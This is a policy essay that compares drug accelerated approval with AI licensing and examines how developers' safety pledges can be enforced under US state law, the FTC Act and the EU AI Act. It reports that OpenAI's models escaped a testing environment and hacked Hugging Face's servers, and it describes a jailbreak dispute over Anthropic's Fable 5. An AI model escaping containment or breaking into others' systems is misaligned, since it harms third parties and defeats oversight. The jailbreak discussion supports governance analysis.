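The FDA may sometimes have had warning that an approval would run into trouble. In its 2025 report, the HHS Office of Inspector General reviewed 24 accelerated approvals and raised concerns about three, all of which the FDA had granted despite doubts among its own reviewers or outside advisers. Two of those drugs are now off the market, and the third's confirmatory trial is delayed.

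### The European record

Urroz-Elizalde, Moraga-Alapont and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional approval of oncology medicines in Europe (2017–2022)*, followed all 26 cancer medicines that the European Commission conditionally authorized in those six years. By the end of March 2025, ten had received full authorization, two had lost or given up their authorization and 14 were still conditional. The initial evidence was thin, since 26 of the 28 studies behind the approvals had no comparison group and all 28 relied on surrogate endpoints.

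Fourteen of the 26 medicines were still undecided, but only four of those had passed their final deadline, going by the dates that Urroz-Elizalde and colleagues list for each medicine. Even those four companies may have submitted their results on time and been waiting for the regulator, since the dates don't show when anyone submitted data. Most of the others still had time because final deadlines were set far ahead, at a median of almost four years after approval and more than five years for nine of the 26 medicines.

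Deadlines can also change. *Postauthorization Changes to Specific Obligations of Conditionally Authorized Medicines* (2019) examined 69 obligations on 26 medicines authorized between 2006 and 2016, and found that 27 (39%) had changed after approval. A change can be sensible, for instance when a trial can't find enough patients. But anyone judging a company's record needs to see the original promise as well as the current one, because a renegotiated deadline won't show up as missed.

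European obligations often have the same weakness as American ones. *The Role of Regulator-Imposed Post-Approval Studies in Health Technology Assessments* covers 36 drugs conditionally approved up to 2018. Only nine of them had an obligation that included a study whose main measure was a clinical outcome.

### Makena

Makena was a weekly hormone injection for pregnant women who had already had a premature baby. The FDA had required a trial, but the drug stayed on the market for years after the trial produced a clear result.

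The original evidence for Makena was a trial of 463 women, stopped early because the benefit seemed clear. Trials that stop early for this reason tend to exaggerate the benefit. Among women who received the hormone, 36.3% gave birth before 37 weeks, compared with 54.9% of those on placebo, according to *Safety review of hydroxyprogesterone caproate in women*. The FDA approved Makena in February 2011. It treated fewer early births as a sign that babies would be healthier and required the company to check this in a second trial, according to the agency's *Makena (hydroxyprogesterone caproate injection) Information*.

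That trial was nearly four times as large, and it finished in 2019, which BioPharma Dive put at 64 months overdue. Approval had made it harder to recruit women in the United States, because doctors there had adopted Makena as standard care and participants in the trial might receive a placebo. *Prevention of Preterm Birth with Progesterone* reports that only 22% of the participants came from the United States, while 61% came from Russia and Ukraine. The rate of early birth was almost the same with the drug (11%) as without it (11.5%), and babies in the treated group were no healthier.

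The FDA reanalyzed the data from the two trials and found no evidence that the drug helped women in any risk group, including those at the highest risk. The trials had enrolled very different women, but the agency found that those differences did not explain the different results.

The FDA's drug center proposed withdrawing Makena in 2020. The company asked for a hearing, which took place in October 2022, and the final decision came on April 6, 2023, two and a half years after the proposal (Craven 2023, *FDA withdraws pre-term birth drug Makena*). Even then, doctors could use up supplies they already had, and some pharmacies could legally keep preparing the active ingredient.

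Makena kept its approval for just over twelve years, roughly eight before the trial finished and four more before the withdrawal took effect. If the trial had finished on time and everything afterwards had taken just as long, the approval would have ended around December 2017. The inspector general estimated that Medicaid spent nearly $700 million on Makena in the four years after that, according to Managed Healthcare Executive. A quicker hearing would also have shortened the approval, but the late trial added more time.

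The FDA also had no alternative to Makena, since no other drug was approved for the same use. Regulators find it hard to take away the only treatment, even one that doesn't work. Rachel Sherman, a former senior FDA official, said in WNYC's *Drugmakers are slow to prove medicines that got a fast track* that the longer a drug sells without a confirmatory trial, the less likely anyone is to establish its benefit. Patients are already taking it, and the company is content to keep selling it.

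The European system's annual renewals should prevent this, but they can be slow. Translarna, a medicine for a muscle-wasting disease, received a conditional authorization in 2014. The EMA first recommended against renewal in 2023. The company appealed, the Commission asked the EMA to reconsider in May 2024, and the EMA repeated its negative opinion several times, according to Duchenne UK's *European Commission decides not to renew the market authorisation of Translarna*. The authorization did not end until March 28, 2025. An expiry date shifts the burden of proof, but it speeds up withdrawal only if the permission lapses while the dispute continues.

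### The reform of December 2022

Congress changed the American system through the Consolidated Appropriations Act in December 2022, while the Makena decision was pending. The FDA can now require that a confirmatory trial be under way before it grants accelerated approval, or begin within a set time afterwards. Companies must report on progress every six months, and the law clarifies the procedure for withdrawing an approval, according to HCPLive. An FDA spokesperson told the Associated Press that the agency could now withdraw approvals "more quickly" (Medical Xpress, 2024).

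The power to require an early start addresses the recruitment problem that slowed Makena's trial. Recruitment is easier before approval, when patients may be able to get the drug only by joining a trial and the company can't sell it until it satisfies the regulator.

*Factors in Time to Full Approval or Withdrawal for Anticancer Medicines* (Tibau, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) provides the best evidence that starting confirmatory trials early matters. It covers 102 uses of cancer drugs that received accelerated approval from the FDA between 1992 and 2022 and were later converted to full approval. Conversion took a median of 2.78 years when the confirmatory trial was already under way at accelerated approval, compared with 5.59 years when it was not. The gap was about the same when drugs that ended in withdrawal were included.

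But the law probably won't cut delays by that much. Part of the difference is the head start. Companies with a promising drug may also be more willing to pay for a trial early, and the researchers did not adjust for such differences. They did find that drugs that turned out to have a large benefit converted faster, in 2.34 years compared with 3.91. And 81 of the 102 already had a trial under way, so the new power could have made a difference for at most the other 21.

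All of those approvals predate the reform or came in the year it passed, so they can't show whether it has worked. Conversion takes about three years, so the drugs approved since then are only now beginning to produce results. Even when the numbers arrive, it will be difficult to tell how much of any change is due to the reform, because the FDA was already getting tougher. The HHS Office of Inspector General found that half of all withdrawals since 1992 happened after January 2021. Liu and colleagues found that the time to withdrawal for cancer drugs had fallen from 9.9 years to 3.6.

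The faster withdrawal procedure may prove the weaker half of the reform. After the Makena decision, lawyers writing on JD Supra expected that companies would still have ample opportunity to propose solutions before losing an approval.

### What carries over to AI

The lesson that applies most directly to AI is to start collecting evidence before granting permission, just as a confirmatory trial should be under way before a medicine is approved. An AI developer has a strong reason to cooperate with the regulator while it is waiting to release a model, and much less reason a month after the release. So if a license depends on outside testing or incident reports, the developer should have hired the testers, given them access and set up its logs before the first customer uses the model.

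Surrogate measures are also a problem for AI licensing. A model's score on a test of dangerous skills stands in for what people will do with it, much as tumor size stands in for survival. If a license requires only further test scores after release, a developer could comply perfectly without anyone learning whether the model is causing harm. At least some conditions should concern real events, such as computer break-ins that investigators trace to the model.

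An AI model is physically easier to withdraw than a medicine if it runs on the developer's own servers, because the developer can switch it off in minutes. *Certified Safe* recounts that in 1937 the FDA had to send out nearly all of its inspectors and chemists to recover a poisonous liquid medicine that killed more than 100 people. But the delay in withdrawing Makena was legal, because the company had a right to a hearing and the hearing took years. To act quickly against a model, a regulator needs the legal power to suspend it before holding a hearing.

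Other features of drug regulation have no counterpart in AI. Makena was the same substance when it failed its trial in 2019 as when the FDA approved it in 2011, so the result applied to the approved drug. A three-year study of a model that its developer keeps updating might describe a version that customers no longer use, so the sample license repeats its misuse test after every update.

Drug regulators also agree on what a good trial looks like. Researchers assign patients to the drug or a placebo at random, and compare outcomes chosen in advance. Congress required evidence of safety in 1938, but did not require trials of effectiveness until 1962. AI has no equivalent standard for most of the dangers that worry regulators. Developers can run randomized experiments much faster than drug companies, by giving one group of users a new safeguard and comparing it with another group. These experiments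 work well for common problems but badly for catastrophic misuse, which is too rare to show up in a comparison and involves people who change their methods when a safeguard stops them. Tumors may also develop resistance to a drug, but people can learn how a safeguard was tested and plan ways around it.

The most important difference is who bears the risk. Accelerated approval exists for people with serious illnesses and few alternatives, who may reasonably accept an unproven drug. Usually the uncertainty is about whether the drug works, and if it doesn't, those patients and their insurers bear most of the loss. A frontier model might help someone attack a hospital or make a weapon, and the victims would be people who never agreed to the risk. Regulators tolerated years of uncertainty about Makena, which was too long even for a drug. For a model of this kind, deadlines should run in days or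 weeks, and early access needs a justification comparable to serious illness, such as defenders urgently needing the model to find flaws before attackers do.

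## When a developer's pledge is legally binding

The sample license's fifth condition is a promise to stop adding users once a model passes a capability threshold. A developer could make that promise on its blog, in sales material for customers, in a safety framework that state law requires it to follow, or to a regulator, which might then make it compulsory. Breaking the promise would have very different consequences in each case, even if the wording were the same.

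| Legal form | What counts as a breach | Who can act | Can the developer take it back? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary statement | Nothing, in law | No official | Yes, at any time |
| Public claim covered by consumer law | A statement likely to mislead customers about something that matters to them | The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and state attorneys general | Yes, for the future, if it does so openly |
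| Safety framework required by statute | Departing from the framework or lying about it | The state's attorney general | Yes, usually by publishing the change and the reasons |
| Commitment made binding by official decision | Departing from the terms of the decision | The authority that made the decision | Only if the authority agrees |

The categories overlap because almost any published pledge is also a statement to customers. The last column matters as much as the penalties, because even a heavy fine for breaking a pledge won't deter a developer that can drop the pledge first.

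### Voluntary pledges from 2023 to 2026

In July 2023, seven leading AI companies pledged at the White House to, among other things, let outsiders test new models before release, protect unreleased weights and develop ways to mark AI-generated content. The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) called the pledges "only a first step" toward binding obligations. Eight more companies, including IBM, Nvidia and Palantir, joined that September, and the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) described the pledges as a "bridge to government action". They led to an executive order, but President Trump rescinded it in 2025, and Congress never turned the pledges into law.

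The Seoul commitments of May 2024 were more specific. Each company pledged to publish a safety framework by the next summit, in February 2025, and, in extreme cases, not to develop or deploy a model if it couldn't keep the risks below thresholds it had set itself. Four more companies later joined the original sixteen, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by METR, the research group that introduced the idea of such frameworks. By December 2025, twelve companies had published a framework. The others had missed the deadline and faced no legal consequence.

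The latest set of pledges is the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities of September 29, 2026, also called the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed it with President Trump. In this one-page document, each company promises four layers of control:

- It will monitor its models' capabilities and behavior during training and deployment.
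- An internal team will check that the monitoring works.
- An outside auditor or evaluator will assess it independently.
- A committee of the company's board will receive the reports and see that problems get fixed.

This is more specific about who inside a company is responsible for safety than the 2023 pledges were. But each company chooses its own auditor, and Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the document sets no single testing method. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank that broadly welcomed the accord, asked who would decide whether a company's controls were "robust" and what would happen if a new developer declined to follow the accord (Cato Institute, 2026). Some large companies have not joined. Microsoft's chief executive attended the White House meeting but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super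 intelligence’ accord*.

In one surprisingly strict passage of the accord, quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*, the companies promise to ensure that their models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways." On a literal reading, a company breaks that promise the first time one of its agents gets into somebody else's system. But nobody has the job of deciding whether a company has broken it. Trump called the accord "morally binding", and Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* reports that the White House announced no means of enforcement.

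In *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, Rost (2026) compares six ways of governing AI, including drug-style device approval and the EU's AI Act, and considers the companies' voluntary commitments the weakest in design. Under the definition of accountability Rost uses, outsiders can observe what a company does and make it explain itself, and someone can impose consequences. The accord's auditors and board committees may help with observation and explanation, at least inside the company, but the accord provides no way to impose consequences.

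### Anthropic's dropped pledge to pause

Another weakness of a voluntary pledge is that the company can change it. All twelve frameworks in METR's comparison include provisions for revising them. Eight of them, including Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, also contained conditions under which the company would stop developing a model.

Before Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026, it had pledged to pause development if a model's capabilities exceeded its safeguards. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that the company had dropped this pledge and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors.

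A company that openly changes a promise before the promise requires anything of it has not broken the promise. Anthropic therefore owed nothing to people who had relied on the earlier version, such as an employee who joined because of it or a legislator who thought it made a law less urgent. Outsiders also learn less from the revised pledge. The old condition depended on the company's own models and safeguards, which an inspector could at least examine. An inspector applying the new one would also need to know how advanced competitors' unreleased models were and how big a lead counts as significant.

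There is a good case for allowing revisions. A framework written in 2023 contains guesses about which capabilities would be dangerous and which tests would detect them, and some of those guesses will be wrong. Holding a company to an outdated test wastes effort it could spend on a better one. Drug regulators accept this too when they renegotiate a company's obligations.

If one careful developer pauses while three careless ones continue, the pause may do little except give the careless ones the lead, so a pledge that applies whatever the others do could make the public less safe. This is a serious argument for changing a unilateral promise to pause, but it also shows why such a promise was never very reliable. Competitive pressure to abandon it is strongest when several companies are close to a dangerous capability, which is when the public would most want someone to stop. The natural remedy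 is a rule that binds all the developers.

A regulator should treat changes that strengthen a pledge, such as replacing a poor test with a better one, differently from changes that weaken it, such as removing the consequence of failing a test. It could let a company strengthen its pledge at once but require a notice period before the company weakens it. The weaker version would apply only to models the company has not yet released.

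### When a broken promise is deception

A voluntary promise can have legal force if people buy a product because of it. Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act prohibits unfair or deceptive business practices. Under the FTC's long-standing test, a statement is deceptive if it is likely to mislead a reasonable customer about something that would affect their decision. The agency doesn't have to prove that the company meant to deceive.

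The FTC used this law to police privacy promises long before most states had privacy laws. It filed complaints against companies for breaking privacy policies that no federal law had required them to publish. These complaints usually ended in orders that bound the companies for 20 years. Facebook accepted such an order in 2012 and paid $5 billion in 2019 to settle charges of violating it.

The Facebook case also shows how slow this route can be. The FTC usually can't fine a company for a first deceptive statement. It has to obtain an order, wait for the company to violate it, and then seek a penalty. A frontier developer might release several generations of models in that time.

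The Cato Institute likewise argued that the FTC could act if the companies broke their promises in the September accord, because they made those promises in public. If this is right, the accord has more legal force than Trump's description implies. However, Duball noted that Trump left out the FTC when he listed the agencies that would deal with AI's bad actors.

The agency is nevertheless investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies. It confirmed the investigation on September 30, 2026, but has not said whether it has found any violation (Keith (2026), in *FTC Opens Probe of AI Giants Anthropic, OpenAI Over Consumer Risks*). In October it sent OpenAI and Anthropic civil subpoenas, which are legally enforceable demands for information. According to Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures*, the agency demanded records of security incidents and safeguards,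 along with some of the companies' marketing material. An investigator would need both to show deception, by comparing what a company told customers with what it was doing.

States have used their own consumer laws to move faster than the FTC. On October 14, Iowa, Kansas, Nebraska, West Virginia, Arkansas, Arizona, Idaho and Montana each sued OpenAI. Mint's *Did Sam Altman put profits before safety?* reports that they accuse the company of misleading people about how safe ChatGPT is, especially for children. These are fairly conventional cases about whether a product was as safe for its users as the seller claimed.

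California's suit, filed on November 16, comes closer to testing a frontier safety pledge. It arose from the July attack in which OpenAI's models escaped a testing environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, another AI company. Attorney General Rob Bonta says OpenAI's promises about safety and security were deceptive because it was developing dangerous models without the necessary safeguards. He has asked a court to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from the conduct, according to the Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). OpenAI replied that the suit appeared to single it out for a problem every major AI lab has identified. It also pointed to the technical reports it had published and the safeguards it had strengthened since the attack.

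Bonta has also brought a claim that doesn't depend on any promise. He argues that the company's disregard for safety created a public nuisance, meaning a danger to the community at large (Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026)). This may matter a good deal, because consumer law fits catastrophic risk poorly. The company that OpenAI's models attacked was not a customer misled by an advertisement. A false claim about how well a developer guards its model's weights might not count as affecting a student's choice of chatbot if the student doesn't care about that security, though a hospital buying the same model probably would care.

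Vague pledges are also harder to enforce. A court can test a claim that a model blocks 99% of dangerous requests, but it would struggle to decide whether a company takes safety "extremely seriously". Judges often treat such boasts as sales talk that no reasonable buyer relies on.

Consumer law generally allows a company to withdraw a pledge. Anthropic could announce that it would no longer pause, which would end its promise from that point. But the change might not apply retroactively. In 2004 the FTC accused Gateway Learning, which sold the *Hooked on Phonics* reading course, of weakening its privacy policy and then applying the new version to information it had collected under the old one. By analogy, a developer that used a safety pledge to sell a year's access to a model might have to keep the pledge for the rest of that year. No court appears to have decided this for an AI safety pledge.

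### State laws that hold developers to their own frameworks

California, New York and Illinois have passed laws that directly address frontier developers' safety promises. Each law covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and the heaviest duties in California and Illinois fall on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Each developer writes its own safety framework, which the law requires it to publish.

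| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed | September 2025 | December 2025, amended March 2026 | July 2026 |
| Main duties begin | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2028 |
| What a large developer must promise | A framework on catastrophic risk, covering thresholds, safeguards, weight security and incidents | Much the same | Much the same, with a yearly outside audit |
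| Is breaking its own framework a violation? | Yes, expressly | Probably, since the amended act follows California's closely | Probably, through the duty to implement the framework |
| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are at risk | 72 hours | 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are at risk |
| Who may sue | The attorney general | The attorney general | The attorney general |
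| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |

California's wording is the clearest. A large developer must "write, implement, comply with" and publish its framework, and the penalties section separately lists a developer that "fails to comply with its own frontier AI framework". So if a company's framework says it will stop adding users at a certain threshold and the company keeps adding them, the state has to show only what the framework required that day and what the company did, not that anyone was misled or hurt.

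The act also forbids large developers from making materially false or misleading statements about their compliance, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, and only the attorney general can bring a case over noncompliance, according to the National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026).

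According to Mondaq, the Illinois act requires large developers to publish, implement and annually update a framework. The duty to implement should cover a company that ignores its framework, although a defendant could argue that one lapse is not a failure to implement. Illinois will have better evidence than California because an outside auditor must check compliance every year. The National Law Review lists the ban on false statements about framework compliance as starting in January 2027, a year before Illinois requires anyone to have a framework. In that first year, the state can punish a developer that lies about following a framework it published voluntarily or under another state's law, but not a developer that has no framework.

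New York's maximum penalties were reduced during negotiations. The legislature originally passed fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. When Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act, her office announced maximums of $1 million and $3 million.

In all three states, people and businesses cannot sue a developer for breaking its framework, although employees who face retaliation for raising concerns have separate protections. Leaving enforcement to one official avoids many weak lawsuits, but it also makes enforcement of a pledge depend on that official's interest, budget and knowledge. Other laws may still allow private lawsuits. Duball reports that OpenAI already faces a class action over the Hugging Face attack under California's law against computer break-ins.

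The maximum fines are tiny for the largest companies. A developer with $20 billion in annual revenue takes in $1 million about every 26 minutes. An attorney general might count each day or each affected model as a separate violation, but a court would have to agree. The small fines may be one reason Bonta's reported claims against OpenAI rest on older laws. A court order to change its practices and give up its profits can affect a company far more than a $1 million fine.

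California also lets developers revise their frameworks. When a company makes a material change, it has 30 days to publish the new version and a justification, according to Mondaq's *California Enacts SB-53*. The state doesn't have to approve the change or find the reasons convincing. A company could therefore drop its promise to stop adding users, explain that competitors had made no such promise, and still comply with the law.

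The law may not cover a company's best-known promises. Anthropic publishes a separate compliance framework for California's law and treats its Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary document. OpenAI also released a Frontier Governance Framework in 2026, which Mondaq describes as designed to match the three states' requirements. Writing a document for regulators is not improper, but a company that keeps its ambitious promises in one document and its legal duties in another may be able to break those promises without violating the statute.

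Congress could also override all three laws. The proposed federal FRONTIER Act would set a single national standard, with its own frameworks and outside audits.

### Commitments that the European Commission can make binding

The EU's AI Act contains the closest legal equivalent to a negotiated license condition. It applies to general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training used more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American figure.

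Under Article 93, if the Commission has a serious concern about a model, it can ask the provider to reduce the risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Before doing so, it can open a "structured dialogue", in which the provider explains itself and may propose a solution. If the provider offers commitments to reduce a systemic risk, the Commission can issue a decision under Article 93(3) that makes them binding and declares that there are no further grounds for action.

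This lets the provider avoid a formal demand and help write its own duties. The Commission gets a specific promise without having to win an argument about what the Act's general words require. The provider can't later revise the commitment on its own, as it could with a voluntary framework. The sample license's fifth condition would work well as such a commitment because it states a test, a threshold and a deadline.

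Under Article 101, the Commission can fine a provider that intentionally or negligently broke the rules up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $20 billion in turnover, the ceiling would be $600 million, compared with $1 million for one violation in California.

Article 101 doesn't clearly let the Commission fine a provider for breaking a commitment made under Article 93(3). It allows fines for failing to comply with a measure "requested under Article 93", but the provider offers the commitment and the Commission doesn't request it, so a lawyer could argue that this ground doesn't cover breaking it. The Commission could reply that the breach infringes the Act more generally, which is also a ground for a fine, or it could make a formal request and punish the provider for refusing. The Digital Services Act, the EU's law on large online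 platforms, avoids this doubt by naming the breach of a binding commitment as a separate ground. Article 101 mentions Article 93(3) commitments only as something the Commission must take into account when it sets the size of a fine.

The Commission's powers to enforce these rules took effect on August 2, 2026, and it does not appear to have used Article 93(3) yet. The amendments to the Act that came into force in July, known mainly for postponing duties on high-risk systems, do not seem to have changed either article.

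European competition law shows how binding commitments can work. In 2009 Microsoft promised to show Windows users a screen from which they could choose a web browser, and the Commission made the promise binding. From May 2011 to July 2012, Microsoft failed to show the screen to about 15 million users, and in 2013 the Commission fined it €561 million. The Commission didn't need to prove that Microsoft had harmed competition, only that it had broken the promise. The breach lasted fourteen months even though anyone installing Windows could see whether the screen was there. A developer's failure to run a test on its own servers would be much harder to notice.

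American officials can achieve something similar by agreement. When OpenAI restructured in 2025, it needed clearance from Bonta, who obtained a binding agreement in return. The agreement required an internal committee to review the safety and security of each model, according to Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), which cites reporting by Politico. Bonta had bargaining power because OpenAI wanted clearance that only he and a few other officials could give. A licensing authority would have the same power whenever a developer wanted to release a model. The attack on Hugging Face came less than a year after the agreement took effect. OpenAI may still have kept this promise in full, because a committee that reviews models does not necessarily examine the environment in which engineers test them.

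### Will developers promise less?

If a company can be punished for breaking its promises, its lawyers will want it to make fewer promises or vaguer ones. This is probably the best argument against turning voluntary frameworks into legal duties.

Suppose a regulator tests a developer's safeguards every quarter against a 99% standard, and the developer expects to fail one test in ten. If the developer promises 99% in its framework, it can expect 0.4 violations a year, which would cost it an average of $400,000 a year at California's maximum penalty. If it promises only "strong safeguards", its expected cost is close to zero, even though the model is no safer.

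An expected cost of $400,000 is negligible for a company with billions in revenue. With fines of $600 million, the expected cost would rise to $240 million, and the company's lawyers would try to remove or weaken every number in the framework. Higher penalties give a developer more reason to keep precise promises but also discourage it from making them. Raising fines without regulating the content of the promises could therefore leave the public with less to enforce.

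The frameworks collected by METR already contain plenty of cautious wording. OpenAI says it will not deploy a model with "High" capabilities until the risks are "sufficiently minimized". Microsoft prefers qualitative thresholds because they offer flexibility. xAI relies more than most on numerical benchmarks, but says only that it "may utilize" them, so it could hardly break its pledge by not using them.

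But METR compiled the comparison before California's law took effect, so it is not good evidence that legal penalties made the companies cautious. Companies also avoid precise promises for other reasons, including uncertainty about what their models will be able to do. Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause less than two months after the law came into force, which would fit an effect of legal penalties, but the reported reason was competition. The separate compliance documents are more suggestive, because they show companies distinguishing what they say from what they accept as a legal duty.

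If a company withdraws a pledge it never intended to keep, nothing is lost, and the remaining pledges become more informative. Withdrawing a pledge does harm when the company would have tried to keep it and others could have held the company to it.

Legislators can respond by deciding what the promise must contain. SB 53 does this weakly. It lists ten subjects that a framework must address, including thresholds for catastrophic risk, protection of weights, response to incidents and the company's internal use of its models. A developer can't omit a subject, but it only has to describe how it "approaches" each one. Writing that it assesses each case using expert judgment might satisfy the statute.

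The EU's Code of Practice goes further. It is a set of detailed measures that providers can sign up to in order to comply with the AI Act. Signatories must define measurable levels of risk in terms of what a model can do, including at least one level that the model has not yet reached. This last requirement is clever because it forces the developer to say in advance what would worry it. A company that waits until a model reaches a threshold can always find reasons to raise it.

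A stronger minimum would also require the developer to commit to a response. For each risk the law names, the framework would have to state a measurable threshold, the test that shows whether a model has crossed it, what the company will do if it has, and how soon. The developer could choose stricter terms but could not omit any of these items. Vague wording would itself be a violation, so it would no longer be the easy option.

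Setting a minimum is difficult because the legislature has to know what to require, and a poor minimum could oblige every company to run the same useless test. Companies may also treat the minimum as the most they need to do. It would help if the statute fixed the parts of the promise and let a regulator update the technical details. It would also help to let developers propose a different test if they can show that it works at least as well.

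Experience can also reveal gaps in a minimum. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI asked California to amend SB 53 to require developers to monitor models for serious incidents during training and testing (Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*). The existing law requires frameworks to address risks from internal use but doesn't specify such monitoring. OpenAI's request may be partly self-interested, since it is already paying for better monitoring and would like its competitors to do the same. This also suggests that a minimum is workable, because a company may support requiring everyone to make a precise promise that it would be reluctant to make alone.

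## The 2026 US restrictions on Anthropic models, lifted on pledges

In June 2026 the US Commerce Department used export law to force two of Anthropic's models off the market. Eighteen days later it lifted the restrictions in return for three pledges. The arrangement resembled a conditional license, but officials created it through letters to one company, without a licensing law.

### From a voluntary order to an export ban

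In April, Anthropic announced Mythos, a model that can find unknown flaws in software and combine them into working attacks. The company staged the release itself, in consultation with US security agencies. Herrera and Nolan (2026) reported in *The week that changed AI* that 12 American technology and financial companies got access first, so that they could repair their systems before attackers found the same flaws. About 40 more got access later.

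President Trump responded with the June 2 executive order on voluntary government access to new models. Under the order's terms, nothing in the scheme authorizes a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" (quoted in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*).

A week later, on June 9, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model with different safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong protections against use in cyberattacks. Mythos 5 had fewer protections and was available only to a small number of trusted partners.

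By June 11, Amazon researchers had found a *jailbreak* (a way around a model's safeguards) for Fable 5. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the discovery to White House officials on a call about something else, and they encouraged him to raise it with Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. The next day the administration gave Anthropic 90 minutes to fix the problem or withdraw the models.

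Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter arrived at 5:21 that afternoon. It was an "is informed" letter, which lets the department tell a single company, privately and with immediate effect, that it needs a license for a particular export. US export rules also treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's home country. Anthropic therefore needed a license before any foreign national, including its own employees, could use either model. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties for noncompliance, according to a Bloomberg report that News Times (2026) carried. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it shut both models down for everyone that evening.

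Lutnick wrote that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern might use the models, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). But his order covered foreigners from every country, and Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes that he didn't explain which military uses the models made possible.

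Officials already had reasons to distrust Anthropic. They had approved a list of 111 organizations for access to Mythos, and Anthropic later told them it had added about 50 more. One was a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of ties to China. A source close to Anthropic said it quickly cut off a telecommunications company when the government asked. Even so, the National Security Agency was pressing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out.

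Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce bureau in charge of export controls, later told a House committee that the decision rested on the government's own evaluation and "wasn't based on a phone call". According to S&P Global (2026), he also said that other departments had not formally reviewed the decision, because letters of this kind don't require such a review.

It is doubtful that export law reaches this far. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) cites three opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, in which the department did not treat the use of software over the internet as an export, as long as the provider transferred no technology or source code. In January 2026 the House passed a bill to extend export law to remote access, which suggests that its members thought existing law did not adequately cover it. Commerce could reply that foreign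 companies can copy many of a model's abilities by asking it huge numbers of questions and training their own model on the answers. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, considered the legal authority at least plausible, partly because an answer that helps someone carry out a cyberattack might itself count as controlled technology. One of Anthropic's customers sued on June 23, but the government withdrew the order a week later, so the courts may never settle the question.

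### The dispute over jailbreaks

Anthropic had never claimed that Fable 5's safeguards would stop everyone. At launch it said that probably no developer could achieve this, and it repeated the point in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published on the night of the order. Its strategy was to make jailbreaks either narrow, so that each unlocked only a specific behavior, or very hard to find, and to watch for any that succeeded. Testers had spent thousands of hours testing the safeguards without finding a universal jailbreak, which would unlock a wide range of dangerous abilities.

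According to press accounts cited by Herrera and Nolan, officials insisted on guardrails that nobody could bypass. Many AI security experts say no known technique can provide such guardrails. An administration official complained in Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) that Anthropic released the model knowing it could be jailbroken. But Anthropic had publicly acknowledged that risk, and it maintains that the government explicitly approved the release.

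The two sides also disagreed about how much damage this jailbreak could do. David Sacks, a White House adviser, said it made a cyber weapon operable and that Anthropic had refused to fix it or pull the model. He accused the company of putting its consumer product ahead of safety, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic meeting with White House to resolve Mythos and Fable AI restrictions*. A source close to Anthropic told Axios that the company had not refused to resolve the issue.

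According to Anthropic, Amazon's researchers had got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic gave the same tasks to other models. Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 found the same flaws, and every model it tried, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the exploit demonstration.

If these results are right, the behavior in Amazon's report added little to what attackers could already do. But Anthropic ran the tests itself, and they covered only the examples in the report, which may not be the most dangerous things the technique could unlock. Some outsiders supported the company. R Street, a free-market think tank, quotes a security researcher who reviewed the findings and thought Amazon's questions were ones ordinary defenders would ask. More than 80 cybersecurity executives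 signed an open letter calling the threat overstated, according to Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026).

Officials needed a way to decide which jailbreaks are serious enough to justify withdrawing a model. No developer could meet a license condition that nobody ever bypass its model's safeguards, so such a condition would amount to a ban. It would be no better to excuse every bypass because the developer had warned that one was possible.

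Anthropic has since begun working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others to draft a system for scoring jailbreaks. The score would depend on how far a jailbreak takes a user beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily it can be turned into an attack, and how easily others could find it.

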